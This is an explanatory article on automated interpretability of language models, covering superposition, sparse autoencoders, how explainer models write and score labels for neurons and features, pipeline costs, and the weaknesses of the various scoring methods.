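# Automated labelling and experiments at scale for interpreting increasingly capable AI models

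## What is inside a language model, and why people cannot label it by hand

Automated interpretability is a branch of AI research that uses one AI model to describe the internal parts of another and to run experiments that test the descriptions. The model under study, or subject model, is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers write a training program that adjusts billions of numbers (the weights) until the model predicts text well. Because nobody writes the rules the model follows, researchers have to find out afterwards what the weights compute. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a working account of a model's insides could let people watch for signs of dangerous behaviour, change the mechanisms behind it, and predict what the model will do in untested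 situations.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a comma. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average in Llama 3, a family of models whose weights Meta has published. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

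Llama-3.1-8B, a member of that family with about eight billion weights, is a convenient example because it is public and, by the standards of late 2026, small. It turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the list through 32 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens (for example, from a name to a later "she" in the same sentence), and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Each part computes something from the list and adds the result to it rather than overwriting it, so the list acts as a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the description goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

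The neurons sit in the MLP. If x is a token's list of numbers, a standard MLP computes

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Working from the inside out, W₁ is a table of weights that turns the 4,096 numbers into 14,336 weighted sums, b₁ shifts each sum up or down, and σ pushes the negative ones towards zero. Each of the 14,336 results is one neuron. W₂ and b₂ then turn the neurons back into 4,096 numbers, ready for adding to the residual stream. (Llama's version also multiplies each neuron by a second weighted sum, which leaves the count the same.)

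An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that some part of a model produces on a given input. On a page of 2,000 characters, or about 500 tokens, the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B produce roughly 229 million activations. Researchers can record all of them exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They can also intervene, which means changing an activation to see how the output changes. For example, they can delete the activation, add to it, or replace it with the value from a different input.

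Recording a neuron's activity and intervening on it can lead to quite different conclusions about its role. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments on neurons that detect French text. In a model with 70 million weights, deleting one such neuron raised the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) by 8%. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, deleting one raised it by 0.2%. "French text" fairly describes when either neuron is active, but the neuron in the larger model has little effect on the model's output, perhaps because other parts carry the same information.

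### Why a neuron rarely has one meaning

Labelling a language model neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an image classifier, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, which make up the attention part of the model, have the same problem.

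The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five made-up features, some more important than others, into two numbers and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

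Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case that shows why overlap can reduce errors. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The readout reports the first feature if h is positive and the second if h is negative. This works except when both features are present, because they cancel to zero and the readout misses both. If each feature is present independently with probability p, both are present with probability p², so the expected number of errors is 2p² per input. Storing only the first feature and always reporting the second as absent gives p errors per input. When p is 1%, overlapping gives 0.0002 errors per input and not overlapping gives 0.01, fifty times as many. Overlapping gives fewer errors whenever p is below one half.

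This arrangement works well for language because most concepts are missing from most sentences. It also gets easier as the number of dimensions, n, grows, because although only n directions can be at exact right angles to each other, the number that can be at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. The drawback is that when one concept is active, others that overlap with it look slightly active too, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

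They also cautioned that it is unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks. Neurons can be polysemantic even when concepts do not overlap, if the network stores the concepts in directions that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with its neurons. Researchers still dispute how much polysemanticity is due to superposition.

If concepts are directions that cut across neurons, then a better parts list would be a list of those directions. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Let h now be a whole list of activations, for instance the residual stream halfway through the model. The SAE computes

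z = σ(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

Here D is a large dictionary in which every column is one direction, or feature. The list z gives the amount of each feature to use, and ĥ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild h by adding those amounts together (U, b and c are further numbers that training sets). In the original form of the method, training makes the following total as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

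The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activations and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty that grows with total feature use, so the SAE does best when it explains each activation with a handful of entries from a dictionary of thousands or millions. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two terms. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

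Neither term measures whether a person could understand a feature. Researchers hope that sparse descriptions will also be intelligible, and to a fair degree they have been. One early SAE extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. But Sharkey and colleagues warn that sparsity stops tracking interpretability if training pushes hard enough for it. They also report that a dictionary can leave out a lot. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

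Researchers choose a dictionary's size in advance, and many of its entries may never switch on, so the size does not show how many concepts a model contains. Shi and colleagues report that about 12 million of the 34 million entries in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, were live.

### How long the labelling would take

An SAE breaks a network into parts called features, which are numbered directions without names. As with neurons, somebody still has to write a label for each feature (a short description of what it responds to or does) and then check that the label is right.

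Suppose a person needs five minutes per neuron to look through the passages where it is most active and write a label. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons, so labelling them all would take about 38,000 hours, or 19 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, about 6.7 million in all, and would take 280 years. At the same rate, the 12 million live features of Claude 3 Sonnet would take 500 years, and they cover only a single point in the middle of the model.

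A company could pay a hundred people to label every neuron in a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B in about ten weeks. But that estimate allows five minutes per neuron, which is optimistic for a neuron with four unrelated meanings and leaves no time for interventions. People would also have to redo much of the work if the developer retrained the model or a researcher fitted a new dictionary.

Researchers have therefore turned to other AI models for the labelling, which raises the question of whether machines can label and test a model's parts reliably, and keep doing so as models grow. A related problem is how to tell that a model has passed human ability if people cannot grade its answers. Both labels and answers are normally checked against human judgment. A label counts as good when someone who looks at the evidence agrees with it, and an answer counts as right when it matches an answer key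 that people wrote. People do not have enough time for all the labels, and they do not know enough to grade answers that go beyond the experts, so hiring more experts may not help with those answers.

### What counts as superhuman performance

Superhuman performance, in the strict sense, means being right, or winning, more often than the best available people on a stated task. Chess programs easily meet this definition. A chess player rated D points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point. An average serious player is rated about 1,500, the best human about 2,840 and the best programs about 3,700. With a gap of 860 points, the human should score less than one point in a hundred games. Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the programs are clearly stronger. The rules of chess determine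 who won, so no person has to judge whether the program's moves were good.

Radiology is a less clear case. In 2017 researchers compared CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with four radiologists. It did better than three of them but worse than the fourth, so it does not meet the strict definition. It is still ahead of nearly everyone, since few people can read an X-ray, and ahead of most specialists in a very small sample. The ranking could also change depending on which errors one counts. A program that misses fewer cases of pneumonia but raises more false alarms might suit an emergency ward better than routine screening.

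For language, the comparisons have often been worse. SuperGLUE is a set of ten English tasks, and by 2023 the best systems scored above the human baseline on six of them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how the human scores were obtained. On most of the tasks, people had answered a small sample of the questions while the systems answered all of them. For BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, the sample was 3% of the test. One task paid its human workers an average of $3.60 an hour, which is unlikely to have encouraged their best work. Some of the answer keys were also wrong. One lists "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, although the accompanying passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

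Mistakes like that may lower people's scores more than machines', because a system trained on thousands of examples from the same source can pick up the quirks of whoever wrote the answer key, while a person who just reads the passage cannot. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that these systems had superhuman ability or that they lacked it. The systems are long out of date, but the measurement problems remain. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found the methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of superhuman ability. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time people had to answer.

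Even with a sound answer key, whether a model exceeds human level depends on which people it is compared with. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that crowdworkers averaged 64% on one set of visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, but that for 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten workers assigned to it found the solution. A model that scores 80% on that set is well above the average worker but well below the combined result of the ten. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is reasonable for comparing AI with people in general but would set a very low standard for a claim about graduate physics. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a more demanding comparison on PhD-level science questions, where experts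 in the relevant field average about 70% and leading models had reached 85 to 88%. That comparison still uses the average expert, and the best one may do considerably better.

Errors in an answer key also limit what a test can measure. Suppose a key has 1,000 yes-or-no answers and 50 of them are wrong. A model that is right every time scores 95%, and a weaker model that has learned the key's mistakes can score higher. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors are mistakes by the people who wrote the key, and measuring further progress requires methods that do not depend on a trusted key.

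## How one model writes labels for the parts of another

To label a model's parts automatically, a program runs the subject model on a large text collection and records how active each unit (a neuron or an SAE feature) is on every token. For each unit, it picks some passages where the unit was active, marks the tokens that activated it, and prompts another model, the explainer, to describe what the marked passages have in common. The program stores this description, usually a phrase or a short sentence, as the unit's label.

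Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels like these, lists feature 9058 in an SAE for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, under the label "James Haley or names like James+last name". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, wrote the label. The site shows the feature's activity on 16,384 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or about two million tokens. A different collection of text, choice of passages, prompt or explainer might have produced a different label.

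### Explaining and simulating GPT-2's neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Most later pipelines build on their method. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 50,000 text excerpts and took their examples for each neuron from the 20 excerpts that activated it most, according to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024). GPT-4 received each excerpt as a list of tokens, one per line, with the neuron's activation next to each token on a scale from 0 to 10.

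GPT-4 will produce a plausible label for almost anything, so the method includes a test. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the label and some text without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token. It gives a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the average of those numbers, weighted by probability, is the simulated activation. The label's score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

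r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 means they are no help.

Suppose a neuron's real activations on eight tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 9, 0, 0) and the simulator predicts (0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 10, 3, 0). The averages are 2.375 and 2.5, the top of the fraction is 98.5 and the bottom is about 105.9, so the score is about 0.93. The simulator missed a weak activation on the fifth token and wrongly predicted one on the seventh, but the score is still high because it found both of the strong ones. If it had predicted 0 instead of 10 on the sixth token, the score would have dropped to 0.47. Halving all of its predictions would not change the score, since correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions and not on their overall size.

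A more direct test replaces GPT-2's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much its output changes. Bills and colleagues tried this, but it took a lot of compute, and they mostly relied on correlation after finding that it agreed reasonably well with the direct test.

Most of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had labels scoring 0.8 or more, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. One reason for the low scores is that many neurons are polysemantic, so no short label fits them. Some may also represent concepts that people have no words for. Even an accurate label of this type describes only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops might be helping the model capitalise the next word, or it might be counting sentences.

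### Which passages the explainer sees

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source AI tools, adapted the method to SAE features, which are far more numerous than neurons. For *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) recorded feature activations on 10 million tokens of web text. They gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. They left the passages whole, with double angle brackets around the active tokens and the activation strengths at the end, instead of listing a number beside every token. The marked phrases for one feature include "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which makes it easy to see that the feature responds to idioms.

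A feature that is never active on the chosen text gets no label. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% were inactive on all 10 million tokens. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were inactive.

The choice of passages also affects how broad the label is. Consider a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". If the strongest activations all involve "don't", an explainer that is shown only those may leave out "won't". If it is also shown weaker ones, it may write "the word stop", which is too broad. Paulo and colleagues found both problems. Labels based on the strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out irrelevant passages, but they missed many passages where the feature was only moderately active. Labels based on the whole range of activations covered more of these passages but were sometimes too vague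 to be useful.

Sampling from the whole range of activations gave better average scores in EleutherAI's tests, as expected, because the tests also drew on the whole range. A narrower label may still be preferable if weak activations are mostly noise, as EleutherAI suspects they often are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. Chance also affects which labels score best. When van der Ben, Roch and colleagues repeated their evaluation in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) with a new random draw of passages, on most measures the ten features with the best labels overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict.

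Another choice is how much attention the prompt draws to the words around the active token. *not all features are created equal* describes a feature in Gemma 3 27B that is active on the slash in "coffee/tea" but not on other slashes. Neuronpedia's prompt instructs the explainer to look first at the most active token in each passage and, if it is always the same, to answer with that token, so the explainer labelled the feature "or". Another method, which uses a small text-comparison model to set how much context to show, gave "coffee or tea". But for a feature about big O notation (which computer scientists use to describe how fast an algorithm runs), the same method showed the explainer only the letter O, and the explainer labelled the feature "exclamations of surprise or uncertainty".

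Some features have no apparent theme, and explainers tend to label them anyway. One such feature in the same model is active on African history, database manuals, Python code and tourist guides to Venice. Neuronpedia's prompt produced the label "hashtags" for it, and a prompt in OpenAI's original style produced "concepts related to specific, focused subjects".

### Writing many labels and keeping the best

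A single prompt can easily miss the pattern, so in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce generated many labels for each neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. They labelled neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

One neuron in its last layer is active in a notice to shareholders, a Russian sentence about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The explainer wrote five candidate labels for it. A label about technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, one about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one about the capital letters A and B scored 0.28. The best label, a list of word fragments containing "ab", as in "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ", scored 0.86. If the explainer had written only one label, it could well have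 been one of the wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues varied the prompt between attempts to get different candidate labels, and scored each label on 20 passages with strong activations and five random passages. Labels that are too broad score lower on the random passages. Prompting a large model to simulate activations for every candidate would have been too slow, so they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict them directly from a label and a passage.

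The average score of the best label rose quickly over the first few candidates and then increasingly slowly, closely following a power law. A curve fitted to results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the results for 26 to 50. To reduce the number of attempts needed, Choi and colleagues trained a better explainer. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it further on the highest-scoring labels. The best of 50 labels from the trained model then scored about as well as the best of 150 from the original.

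They used this explainer to write 25 labels for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones. Llama's neurons can have negative activations because its MLP includes an extra multiplication. Picking the best of 25 favours labels that happened to suit the scoring passages, but on fresh passages, scores for a sample of 100 neurons differed by only 0.04 on average.

Choi and colleagues found that marking the active tokens gave better labels than OpenAI's lists of numbers, which break up the text. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made the labels worse, they suspect because it made the candidates too similar. EleutherAI also saw no benefit from step-by-step reasoning, and reports that it led models to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

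### What a run costs

Transluce's run used about 51 billion input tokens and cost about $21,000, including the computing time for simulation.

Simpler methods cost much less. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its own pipeline would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Most of the saving comes from scoring. Simulating a feature on five passages took about 24,000 prompt tokens, while a simpler test, in which a model only picks out the passages that fit the label, took fewer than 800. At Claude's prices, a million labels cost $3,400 to write and $96,000 to check by simulation.

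By 2026 a basic label cost far less than a cent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) measured the usage for a single GPT-4o-mini label as 727 tokens, which cost $0.0002. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) estimates that writing and evaluating a label costs $0.0235 at OpenAI's standard prices. The table scales each figure to 1.5 million units, excluding the cost of running the subject model.

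| Source and explainer | What the price covers | Per unit | 1.5 million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, earlier methods | Label and simulation score | $0.13 | $200,000 |
| EleutherAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Label and cheaper score | $0.006 | $8,500 |
| EleutherAI, Llama 3.1 | Label and cheaper score | $0.0009 | $1,300 |
| Choi and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 50 candidate labels, all simulated | $0.046 | $69,000 |
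| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, GPT-4o-mini | One label, no score | $0.0002 | $300 |
| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, OpenAI prices | Label and evaluation | $0.0235 | $35,000 |

The cost depends heavily on the explainer. GPT-5.4, a much stronger OpenAI model, costs about 67 times as much as GPT-4o-mini at the prices Marin-Llobet and Ferrando list, which would raise the $300 to about $20,000. If the explainer also works as an agent that tests and revises its labels, they project $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4, or $186,000 for 1.5 million features. That may be too low, since their projection for GPT-4o-mini is only a third of the cost they measured.

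These sums are small for a large AI company, but they have become substantial for anyone else because dictionaries have also grown. One published set of dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B has 262,144 features for each of 62 layers, or about 16 million in total. In 2026 Neuronpedia still described labels from frontier models as expensive, and scores as more expensive than labels.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* saves money by labelling only the features that matter for a particular prompt. Between 4,000 and 5,200 features were active on a typical prompt in the two models it examined, and labelling and evaluating all of them would cost around $100. The method first estimates how much each feature contributes to the output and keeps at most 100, which reduces the cost to $2.35.

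### Labels based on a unit's output

The labels so far describe the text that activates a unit. That text can be a poor guide to the unit's effect on the output, as with the neurons that detect French text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 neurons and found that even the most confident labels had high error rates. It also found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts their labels named.

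Other units make sense only in terms of their output. EleutherAI found a feature in a small model, Pythia, that is active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. When EleutherAI also gave the explainer the tokens that the feature makes more likely (" her", " she", " herself"), the explainer changed its label to mention female pronouns.

There are two simple ways to find those tokens, and Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared both with the usual method. The cheaper one uses only the model's weights. At its last step, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The same can be done with a single feature's direction d:

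scores = W · norm(d)

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. The explainer writes a label from the top and bottom 50 tokens. The other method, an intervention, runs the model on 32 short random passages, with and without the feature fixed at a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

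One feature activates on passages about competition in business and society, and it promotes tokens about war. Together, the passages and tokens suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war", which neither would show alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label against both the unit's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the unit more on average than the second five. For the output test, they amplified the unit while the subject model continued an open-ended prompt such as "I think", then did the same with two random units. They asked a judge model which of the three sets of text matched the label. A judge that guessed at random would be right a third of the time.

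Labels based on the strongest activations did better on the input test, while labels based on the weights or the intervention did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activation-based labels passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for weight-based labels and 74% for intervention-based labels. For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, activation-based labels passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for weight-based labels and 55% for intervention-based labels. Giving the explainer both input and output evidence usually worked best on both tests. A large share of labels still failed the output test, so even a label based on both kinds of evidence is an uncertain guide to what amplifying a feature will do.

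Output-based labels can also help with "dead" features, for which nobody has found any activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens that some of these features promote to work out what text might activate them, and found passages that did.

Paulo and colleagues suggest that output-based labels may become more useful as models improve. To predict when a feature will be active, an explainer has to approximate everything the subject model computes up to that point, which could be very hard if the subject model is more capable than the explainer. The feature's effect on the output may still be simple, though this seems most plausible for later layers. In early layers, a feature often affects the output only through many further steps of computation, so its direct effect on token scores may reveal little.

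Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, extend the weight-based approach to polysemantic neurons. Their method, ROTATE, starts from the vector of weights a neuron uses to read from or write to the residual stream. It searches for nearby directions that strongly affect only a small set of tokens, on the theory that each such direction represents a single concept. After finding each direction, it hides those tokens and searches again, up to 50 times. An explainer labels each direction, and the labels are then combined into a description of the whole neuron.

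In head-to-head comparisons, these descriptions won two to three times as often as Transluce-style labels and beat labels that combined activating passages with promoted tokens. The search itself needs no text, although the explainer received activating passages when labelling the individual directions. The main tests covered 100 neurons in each of two layers in two models. The method worked best in middle and late layers.

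### Larger explainers and human labellers

OpenAI found in 2023 that label scores rose slowly with the size of the explainer, and that even GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. In EleutherAI's 2024 experiments, larger explainers also wrote better labels, but by then the best models' labels were similar to human ones. The human labels in that comparison came from one researcher, who labelled only 35 features. In later tests on more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues found that labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B. However, they had designed their prompts around Llama, and they think Claude might have done better with prompts designed for it.

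Training can make up for an explainer model's smaller size. In its last step, Transluce trained an explainer with eight billion weights on the best labels for 8,000 neurons. This explainer scored higher than the specially trained GPT-4o-mini that had produced those labels.

Transluce also ran the most careful comparison between automated labels and a person's. Four researchers tried labelling neurons, and the one with the best scores went on to label 100 of them. Each neuron took 3.6 minutes, so labelling the whole model at that pace would take 14 years. The researcher could check each draft label against the simulator and revise it, and wrote about three drafts per neuron. On new passages, the automated labels scored 0.61 on average and the researcher's scored 0.55. The automated label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

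Some of that lead may come from the program choosing from 25 candidates while the researcher chose from three. The simulator was also trained on machine-written labels, which could have given similar labels an advantage, so Choi and colleagues rescored everything with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automated label scored higher for 65 neurons. The program therefore did at least as well as a skilled person at writing labels that another model can use to predict activations. However, EleutherAI points out that the labels they find most helpful do not always score highest.

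## How labels are scored, and what a high score can hide

Scoring labels by simulation takes too much compute to use more than a few passages per unit. Paulo and colleagues suggest treating a label as a classifier that helps a reader tell text that activates the feature from text that does not. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly every token, so most of the difficulty is in predicting whether it is active, not how strongly. They introduce four scores based on this idea and a fifth based on the feature's effect on the model's output.

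### Five cheaper scores

In detection, the scorer (another language model) is given the label and five passages with no tokens marked. For each passage, it answers 1 if the feature should be active somewhere in it and 0 if not. The score is the share of correct answers. The scorer does not have to identify which tokens are active, so detection cannot show that a label describes the right kind of passage but the wrong word in it. For example, a feature that is active on footballers' surnames could get a good detection score with the label "football reports".

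In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer outputs 1 if every marked token fits the label and 0 otherwise. The score is again the share of correct answers. Fuzzing fails to penalize labels that name the right sort of token but omit the context it needs. One feature in Gemma 2 9B had a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in all sorts of passages. Fuzzing can also fail to penalize labels that are vague about position. A label about web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to recognize that the marked text was a link, while the simulator had to predict which parts of the link were active.

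Surprisal scoring uses a base model, which has been through text prediction but not chat training, and asks it no questions. The model reads the label and then a passage, and the program records how probable the model finds the passage. The program then does the same with a stock label, "Various unrelated sentences". If x is the passage, z the label and z₀ the stock label, the label's value for that passage is

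log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A good label should have a higher value for passages that activate the feature than for those that do not. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher value than a random non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance. Because the value is summed over every token in the passage, a label that gives the passage's topic can score well even if it is wrong about which token matters.

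Embedding scoring takes the least compute. A model with 400 million weights turns the label and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The score is the AUROC of the similarity between label and passage. Like surprisal, it can be high for a label that gets the topic right but the token wrong. One label about words for movement and progression scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages did mention motion, but the simulator picked the wrong words. Embedding scoring also gives low scores to some good labels. A label about conjunctions was correct for "plus" in "plus installation and construction costs" and scored 0.73 on simulation, but only 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about building costs does not resemble a description of conjunctions.

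For intervention scoring, the subject model writes text twice, once normally and once with an intervention on the feature. The scorer reads each text, and the program computes how probable the scorer then finds the label:

S = average of log p(z | altered text) − average of log p(z | normal text)

Paulo and colleagues compare interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far each one shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Otherwise, a very strong intervention could score well by making the model produce the same few words every time, which is easy to describe. Intervention scoring measures only a feature's effects, so it cannot catch a label that is wrong about what activates the feature. But it can identify interpretable features that make sense only in terms of their output, like the one for female pronouns in Pythia. Across features, fuzzing and intervention scores had a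 slight negative correlation.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages. Fuzzing scores matched these ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32). Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, using 100 examples per feature, costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for simulation. Embedding costs about $50, so it may be useful for filtering out the worst labels first.

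### Rare units and balanced tests

EleutherAI's tests use 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples for each feature, but most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of ordinary text.

Suppose a label gives the right answer 90% of the time on both kinds of example, so it scores 0.90 on a balanced test. Suppose also that its unit is active on one token in 1,000. In a million tokens, the unit is active on 1,000 and inactive on 999,000. A scorer using the label flags 900 of the active tokens and 99,900 of the inactive ones. Only 900 of the 100,800 flagged tokens, or 0.9%, are true activations. In general, if the unit is active on a share π of tokens, and the scorer flags a share r of the active tokens and a share f of the inactive ones, the share of flagged tokens that are correct (the precision) is

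precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Cutting f from 10% to 1% raises precision to only 8%. A small test can easily miss the remaining errors, because a scorer that wrongly flags 1% of inactive tokens has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them. Precision can be higher when whole passages are scored. If the unit is active on one token in 1,000, at most 3.2% of 32-token passages can contain an active token, and the original 90% label would have a precision of up to 23%.

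How much this matters depends on how the label is used. A label that is right 90% of the time on active tokens may be good enough to explain why a feature already known to be active is active. But someone who uses such labels to predict which features will be active on a text will mostly be wrong.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring labels. They made a correct label too narrow by removing half of the examples it covers, or too broad by adding random examples until it covered twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases, but only five did so reliably: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (IoU). IoU divides the number of examples where the label applies and the unit is active by the number where at least one of these is true. If a unit is active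 on one token in 1,000, doubling the label's coverage lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive tokens, falls only from 1 to 0.9995.

The correlation score of Bills and colleagues also fails if half of the passages are chosen because they activate the unit strongly. Researchers usually choose passages this way to save money. With that mixture, the score dropped for only 60% of the overly broad labels, compared with over 99% with randomly sampled passages. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why some of OpenAI's highest-scoring labels for GPT-2 did badly in later tests. They also found that tests on text written to fit the label favour labels that are too narrow, which is a concern for the input test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used.

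Random sampling would fix the balance, but it takes about 100,000 tokens to find 100 activations of a unit active on one token in 1,000. Paulo and colleagues suggest a less compute-intensive option, which is to pick harder non-activating passages, such as ones that activate a similar feature. These could show that "the word stop" is too broad a label for a feature that activates only on "don't stop".

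A label's score also depends on details of the test that have nothing to do with the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, where 1 means all of it and values below 0.5 are poor. When they only reworded the labels, detection got 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models they tested, while fuzzing got 0.24 and 0.27. Fuzzing, the score that agreed best with people's ratings, is therefore also very sensitive to wording. When they drew new passages, detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07.

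Averages over many features were steadier. In the smaller model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But small differences between dictionaries could still come from the test, because the sample of passages explained 59% of the variation in that model's simulation scores, while the type of SAE explained less than 7%. Larger differences are more convincing. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average score of 0.866 for 100 neurons in a model designed to have few active neurons, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

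### Labels in other languages and scripts

Most evaluations test labels in a single language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether labels still hold when the same content appears in a different language, script or wording. Serbian is useful for testing the effect of script because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without loss. The two versions of a sentence therefore differ only in script.

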